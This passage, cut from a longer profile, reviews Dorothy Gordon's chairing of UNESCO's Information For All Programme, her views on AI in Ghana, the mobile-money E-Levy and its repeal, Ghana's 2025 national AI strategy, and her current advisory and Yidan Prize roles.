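The largest product of her term was the 25-page plan for 2023 to 2029. UNESCO's *Information For All Programme (IFAP)* (2023) commits the programme to speeding up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and to working more closely with outside partners across its six priorities. ICEGOV's *Enhancing capacity to implement evidence-based assessment and policy improvement* (2023) advertised a workshop, run with the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br, to promote the plan to Latin American governments.

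The Jamaica National Commission for UNESCO's *IFAP meetings, 13-14 November 2023* (2023) shows that Cordel Green of Jamaica, a vice-chair, presented IFAP's progress report to UNESCO's General Conference that month, which may mean that Gordon was no longer chair. Digital Watch's *UNESCO IFAP focuses on digital inclusion* (2026) names Ambassador Salih Abdullah as chair, so the several biographies that still give Gordon that title, including the one at Yidan Prize, are out of date.

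Gordon also served on the board of the UNESCO Institute for Information Technologies in Education, though it is unknown when she joined. World Science Forum listed her as a current member in 2019. Her Yidan Prize profile calls her a former member while still describing her as IFAP's Chair. If both descriptions were correct when the profile was written, she had left the board by 2023.

### How much credit belongs to the Chair

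A chair can run meetings well, speak for the programme and persuade others to organise things. Gordon seems to have persuaded others to organise the 2020 conference. It would be wrong to treat the strategic plan as hers, because it needed the agreement of the Council's member states and the work of UNESCO's staff.

By Gordon's own test, results inside countries matter more than the plan, and the evidence of those results is limited and not very encouraging. In May 2026 Digital Watch reported that a new manual of operations was meant to guide the "revitalisation" of the national committees, and that UNESCO was still encouraging governments to set them up. These committees are the main way for IFAP's aims to reach national policy, and they evidently still needed work three years after she left, despite her call to focus on countries. She bears little of the blame, since only governments can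 create a committee and the Chair cannot make them do so.

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence was adopted while Gordon chaired IFAP, but it came from a separate process. According to IFLA's *The UNESCO General Conference* (2021), UNESCO's 193 member states decided on the ethics of AI, among other matters, at their General Conference, a much larger body than the IFAP Council. Information ethics is one of IFAP's priorities, but Gordon's role as chair does not show that she helped to write the Recommendation.

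## Her views on AI and Ghana's digital policy, and her current work

Gordon's clearest early statement on AI was a talk she gave in Montréal on 28 May 2019, while she was chairing IFAP. Jean Lebel, president of Canada's International Development Research Centre, had invited her. The host, Montreal's International Forum, listed her topics in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on International Development* (2019): international cooperation on ethical AI; the state of skills, data and regulation in several African economies; and whether African innovators could meet the continent's demand for AI.

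She thought AI offered real opportunities to poorer countries, according to AI4D's *UNESCO's Dorothy Gordon* (2019), a short summary of the talk. But she warned that there were "decision makers with no ability to judge whether the technology they're being sold" would deliver. The written record doesn't include any remedy she proposed. AI4D also pointed readers to a recording and to a French interview with Radio-Canada, but neither is easy to find now.

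Her point applies to any large computer purchase, because the seller knows the product better than the buyer and has a reason to exaggerate. An AI system may also work well on data from one country but make more mistakes in another, so a Ghanaian ministry can learn little from a good demonstration abroad. Somebody has to test the system on local data before the ministry pays for it. Training officials to do that would help, but trained people can leave, and Gordon later said that Ghana's best programmers were taking remote jobs with foreign companies.

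### The 2024 chapter on Ghana

She gave a much fuller account of her views in *Stability and Innovation* (Gordon, 2024), a chapter on Ghana in a review of national developments. The World Summit Awards, an international competition for digital projects with a social purpose, published the review. She sits on the competition's board and was a juror that year, so she had a stake in the Ghanaian winners she praises. She wrote the chapter in March 2024, when damage to submarine cables had disrupted internet services across Ghana, and the country seemed to her to have no adequate backup.

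Gordon expected AI tools to worsen the false news that was already polarising Ghanaian politics. Parties were investing in social media and recruiting influencers, and she wrote that there was evidence they were also using firms like Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters. She called for research into whether such profiling was a real factor in Ghana's elections, but didn't claim it had changed a result. She also noted that online abuse discourages women from standing for office.

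Gordon wrote that the large platforms had announced they would monitor the use of AI around elections in Europe, but had announced nothing similar for Africa. Ghana was due to vote that December. She gives no source for the comparison, so it is best taken as her own observation at the time.

Her other main concern was language. Most of the internet is in English, and she cites a Ghana Statistical Service estimate that more than 8 million Ghanaians over the age of six were functionally illiterate, most of them women. Government services in written English are of little use to them. Voice technology could help a great deal, since people who cannot read can already use it to find and make content in their own languages. But there were only very basic tools for translating government documents into those languages.

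Gordon put part of the blame on universities. Computational linguistics, the field behind machine translation and speech recognition, was not yet established in Ghana. Building a speech system for a Ghanaian language requires recordings, people to transcribe them, and researchers who understand both the grammar and the software. Departments that rarely work together are unlikely to produce those researchers. Her account leaves out some work elsewhere, such as that of Ghana NLP, a group working on local languages that Ghana's later AI strategy names among the country's strengths.

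The chapter ends with four recommendations:

- Coordinate digital policy across the whole government, and run a national campaign on digital literacy and more advanced computer skills.
- Pay for content in local languages and English, including translations of important government documents and support for online services.
- Teach people about platforms and data.
- Have the government lead investment in backup international connections and in the local networks that reach people's homes.

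None of these mentions AI. Most of what she wanted was already worth doing before ChatGPT existed, and AI mainly makes it more harmful not to have done it.

### Whether government helps or hinders

Gordon reports that companies, academics and civil society groups generally believe digital projects succeed when the government is not involved. She thinks the cause is probably the government's "cash cow" mentality, its habit of introducing or raising taxes on digital services. Yet three of her four recommendations would give the government more to run or pay for.

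Her examples don't all support the general view either. She credits Mahamudu Bawumia, then vice-president, with championing mobile money interoperability, which lets a customer of one phone company send money to a customer of another. A company with a large network has little reason to offer this voluntarily, because customers tend to stay if leaving would make it harder to pay their friends. She also says the national identity card made government services easier to use.

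She presents Nandimobile and SnooCode as examples of Ghanaian innovation. RIS had credited both start-ups to the state-backed Centre she used to run, but in the chapter she says the Meltwater incubator in Accra nurtured Nandimobile and does not mention the Centre. This makes the Centre's share of the credit look smaller.

The two halves of her position are consistent if government concentrates on what companies will not pay for. A spare cable route benefits every phone company, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay for it. Teaching older people to recognise fraud earns companies little money. Her argument leaves unclear how government would fund this work. She objects to taxes on digital use and complains that the big foreign platforms pay no tax on their local earnings, but she does not explain how Ghana could collect that tax.

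### The electronic transfer levy

The tax Gordon examines most closely is the electronic transfer levy, or E-Levy, which applied to mobile money. Mobile money lets people store and send money through a phone account without a bank account. She calls it the most important tool of empowerment that digital technology has brought to Ghana, and says the women who run much of the country's informal business have adopted it enthusiastically.

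In November 2021 the finance minister proposed a 1.75 per cent levy on electronic transactions above 100 cedis (then about US$16) a day, according to Oni and Gasparri's *Ghana Announces Electronic Levy*. The levy started in May 2022 at 1.5 per cent.

The government had a reasonable case for the levy. Anyidoho explains in *New data on the e-levy in Ghana* that it was short of money after the pandemic and wanted to depend less on foreign aid. Supporters also saw the levy as a way to collect tax from informal workers, who they believed paid little. And it looked easy to collect, because phone companies already record every transfer.

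But the levy was charged on the amount transferred, not on the profit. Suppose a trader who has used up her daily allowance sends a supplier 1,000 cedis for stock that will earn her a profit of 50 cedis. At 1.5 per cent, she pays 15 cedis, almost a third of that profit. She can avoid the charge by paying in cash. Anyidoho found that the levy burdened the poorest most.

Gordon's evidence comes from *The impact of electronic levy on mobile money transactions*, by the economist Paul Takyi (2025). Takyi used monthly data from January 2019 to February 2023 to forecast mobile money use without the levy, then compared the forecast with actual use. The value of transactions was about 47 per cent lower than forecast, their number 24 per cent lower, and the value of transfers between different networks 49 per cent lower. The first two figures imply that the average transaction was about 30 per cent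 smaller than forecast, which suggests that people moved their larger payments elsewhere. Gordon also notes Takyi's finding that the effect faded.

Other studies also found that use fell at first. *The E-levy in Ghana* (2023), published by the mobile operators' trade association, GSMA, found that customers turned away from mobile money in the first nine months. Its author, Penteriani, acknowledges support from Ghana's telecoms industry body, whose members stood to lose business. *The Effect of the Electronic Transactions Levy (E-Levy)*, a more independent study by Turkson, Quartey and colleagues at the University of Ghana, found that the agents who run mobile money stalls lost customers and turnover.

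There is less agreement about the longer term. Carreras, Diouf and Niesten (2024), in *The Ghana E-Levy*, found a short-term fall followed by a positive effect, especially on payments to formal merchants. *The Impact of Ghana's Electronic Transfer Levy (E-Levy) on Mobile Money Adoption* (2026), which uses data to December 2025, links each percentage point of levy to a fall of about 22 per cent in value. At the original rate that is roughly 31 per cent, well below Takyi's estimate. The number of active accounts held fairly steady, and some users switched to GH-Link, a payment platform the levy did not cover.

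Carreras and colleagues found that the levy also raised far less revenue than first projected. This supports Gordon's doubt that the politicians who designed it understood the sector.

John Mahama, who became president in January 2025, had promised to abolish the E-Levy. His finance minister held talks on how to do so without harming Ghana's programme with the International Monetary Fund, MyJoyOnline reported. Mahama signed the repeal that spring, according to Yire's *President Mahama assents to Bills repealing E-Levy/Betting Tax/Emissions Tax* (2025). By then the rate was 1 per cent. The repeal took effect on 2 April 2025, and companies had to refund anything they charged from that day on, according to EY's *Ghana's Parliament amends tax laws following the 2025 budget statement presentation* (2025).

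Mobile money did not visibly grow faster after the levy was repealed. The value of transactions grew by 57.9 per cent in 2024, with the levy still in force, according to MyJoyOnline, and by 50.8 per cent in 2025, to 4.54 trillion cedis, according to central bank data reported in Rainbow Radio's *Mobile money transactions cross GH¢4.5 trillion mark in 2025* (2026). Mumuni's *Mobile money transactions hit GHS492.9bn in June* (2026) gives a value of 492.9 billion cedis for June 2026, up from 323.2 billion a year earlier. The 2026 study likewise found no statistically significant effect from the repeal.

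These totals are not adjusted for inflation, and they cannot show how fast mobile money would have grown without the levy. Still, they make Gordon's statement that the levy "stifled" growth more convincing for 2022 than for the year she wrote it.

### Ghana's AI strategy

The same government has since adopted a ten-year plan for AI. It released the *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, 2025) in December 2025, and Mahama launched it in Accra the following April. He said Ghana would not be "just a passive consumer" of new technology (Wolfenden, 2026, *Ghana Launches First National AI Strategy to Drive Inclusive Growth*). The communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, also announced plans for an Emerging Technologies Bill to give responsible AI a legal basis.

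The strategy and Gordon's chapter have much in common, but there is no evidence that she influenced the strategy. The ministry held its consultation workshops in 2022, and CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025) dates an earlier version of the strategy to October 2022, well before her chapter. The strategy's acknowledgements include the Centre, which she had left in 2016, but not Gordon herself.

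Gordon and the ministry are closest on language. The ministry wants a centre of excellence for natural language processing, more datasets in local languages and digital copies of oral histories. It also wants a trillion tokens (the pieces of words that language models learn from) of Ghanaian data by 2030. The target has no minimum for Ghanaian languages, so most of the data could be in English. Gordon's request that ministries translate their main documents was more modest and easier to check.

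The strategy proposes an independent Responsible AI Authority to coordinate institutions and carry out the plan. It also recommends a National AI Office to oversee policy and coordinate ministries. Unless the government clearly separates their duties, having two coordinating bodies could recreate the problem that Gordon wanted a joint approach to solve.

The plan for public education covers teachers, young people, disabled people and informal workers. Its key recommendations do not mention older people, although Gordon had wanted special programmes for them because they are easy targets for fraud. The ministry recognises that deepfakes and personalised disinformation can deceive citizens, but none of the key recommendations covers elections or platforms' duties to African voters.

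The biggest difference is over infrastructure. The strategy reports average 4G coverage of 41 per cent in rural areas and 88 per cent in towns, and it calls for better connectivity and for innovation hubs outside Accra. Its most precise targets concern computing power. To power the machines, it calls for Ghana's energy capacity to grow by between half and one order of magnitude every year. Even the lower rate, a factor of about three, would multiply capacity ten-thousandfold in eight years. The strategy also lists limited access to reliable electricity as a national weakness. Its key recommendations do not include backup for the submarine cables, whose failure Gordon was living through when she wrote.

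The target for AI's contribution to the economy is also high, at 500 billion cedis by 2035. As MyJoyOnline pointed out, that is more than a third of Ghana's output in 2025. High targets can attract investors and prompt ministries to act, but they are of little help in deciding what to buy first.

Gordon's Montréal warning applies most directly to the public sector. The strategy would train civil servants to design, lead and carry out AI projects, which should make them better at buying AI systems. It would also build GhanaChat, a language model trained on government data, and require every agency to use it. The ministry argues that officials who use foreign systems may send confidential information abroad. That concern is sensible and similar to Gordon's about dependence on foreign technology. But local software can also fail, and requiring agencies to use a product that has not been built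 leaves officials no chance to judge whether it works.

Isaac Wiafe, a professor of information technology, made a similar argument in a July 2026 lecture titled "Why AI is Irrelevant to Ghana". He said AI would have limited value in Ghana unless its designers set out to solve local problems and strengthen national capacity, according to the University of Ghana's *AI Must Serve Ghana's Development rather than Deepen Digital Dependence*.

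### Current roles

Gordon now works as a consultant and adviser and holds several part-time posts. In most of these posts she influences other people's projects rather than running a programme of her own. She is a board member of the World Summit Awards and its national expert for Ghana, which lets her support start-ups there. Chatham House lists her as an associate fellow in its International Security Programme and its Gender and Growth Initiative.

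Her one formal role in AI governance has been with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body that joined forces with the OECD in mid-2024. This is the least clearly documented of her roles. The Creative Commons profile does not name the expert working group she belonged to, and it still lists her as Chair of IFAP, a post she no longer holds, so her membership may also have ended. *Working Group on Responsible AI* describes one of the partnership's groups, which produced reports on gender equality in AI and on how governments disclose the algorithms they use. There is no evidence that she worked on either subject, though both would suit her.

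She is also a trustee of the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for digital services designed with children in mind and takes no money from technology companies. In March 2025 the foundation launched a Children & AI Design Code, a procedure for considering children at every stage of an AI system's life. The code is not evidence of Gordon's own views, because trustees oversee a charity but do not usually write its publications. The foundation's *Reclaiming AI for the next generation* quotes its founder, Beeban Kidron, and its executive director, but not Gordon.

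An undated profile from the World Summit Awards (WSA) also lists a board position at Yoti, a British company that sells digital identity and age checks. No other source confirms it. Details of the position would be useful because stricter rules to protect children online can increase demand for age checks.

Gordon still appears to be on the board of UNESCO's Institute for Information Technologies in Education. Her 2024 chapter describes her as continuing on the board, and the Yidan Prize Foundation's *2025 Yidan Prize Awards Ceremony* (2025) lists her as a member, although the Yidan Prize profile describes her as a former member.

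Gordon heads the Yidan Prize's judging panel for education development, a post that involves more money than her others. Each year's award is worth HK$30 million (about US$3.8 million), half of it for expanding the winners' work. Her panel is part of a larger committee, so she does not choose the winners alone, but she explains the choices in public.

In 2024 the award went to Can't Wait to Learn, which teaches reading and mathematics on solar-powered tablets to children whose schooling has been disrupted by conflict. In an interview, *Dorothy K. Gordon tells more about our 2024 Yidan Prize* (Yidan Prize Foundation, 2024), she praised the programme for being rigorously tested and for working without a constant connection. She also welcomed a move towards choosing school technology based on evidence, which is the nearest she has come to a practical answer to the problem she described in Montréal.

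The 2025 winner was Mamadou Amadou Ly, whose organisation ARED teaches Senegalese children first in a language they know and then in French as well. According to Gordon's citation, published by the Yidan Prize Foundation, struggling pupils in one programme improved by 74 per cent at recognising letters and 134 per cent at reading words within a year. The citation does not compare them with similar children outside the programme, who would also have learned something in that time. At the ceremony, Gordon stressed local expertise and ARED's use of open licences (Gordon, 2025, *Dorothy K. Gordon gives a speech*).

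In 2026 the panel's award went to Susan Walker, Sally Grantham-McGregor and Susan Chang-Lopez for Reach Up, which helps parents in more than 21 countries play and talk with young children. The Yidan Prize Foundation (2026) quotes Gordon on Reach Up's combination of evidence, partnership and local leadership.

Neither that statement nor her 2025 speech mentions AI, and her public comments on the subject from those two years are very scarce. Her 2024 chapter is therefore still the best guide to her views, although it predates most of the AI systems now in use. The foundation chose education in the age of AI as the theme of its December 2026 summit in Hong Kong, but *2026 Yidan Prize Summit* (Yidan Prize Foundation, 2026) does not list her among the speakers.
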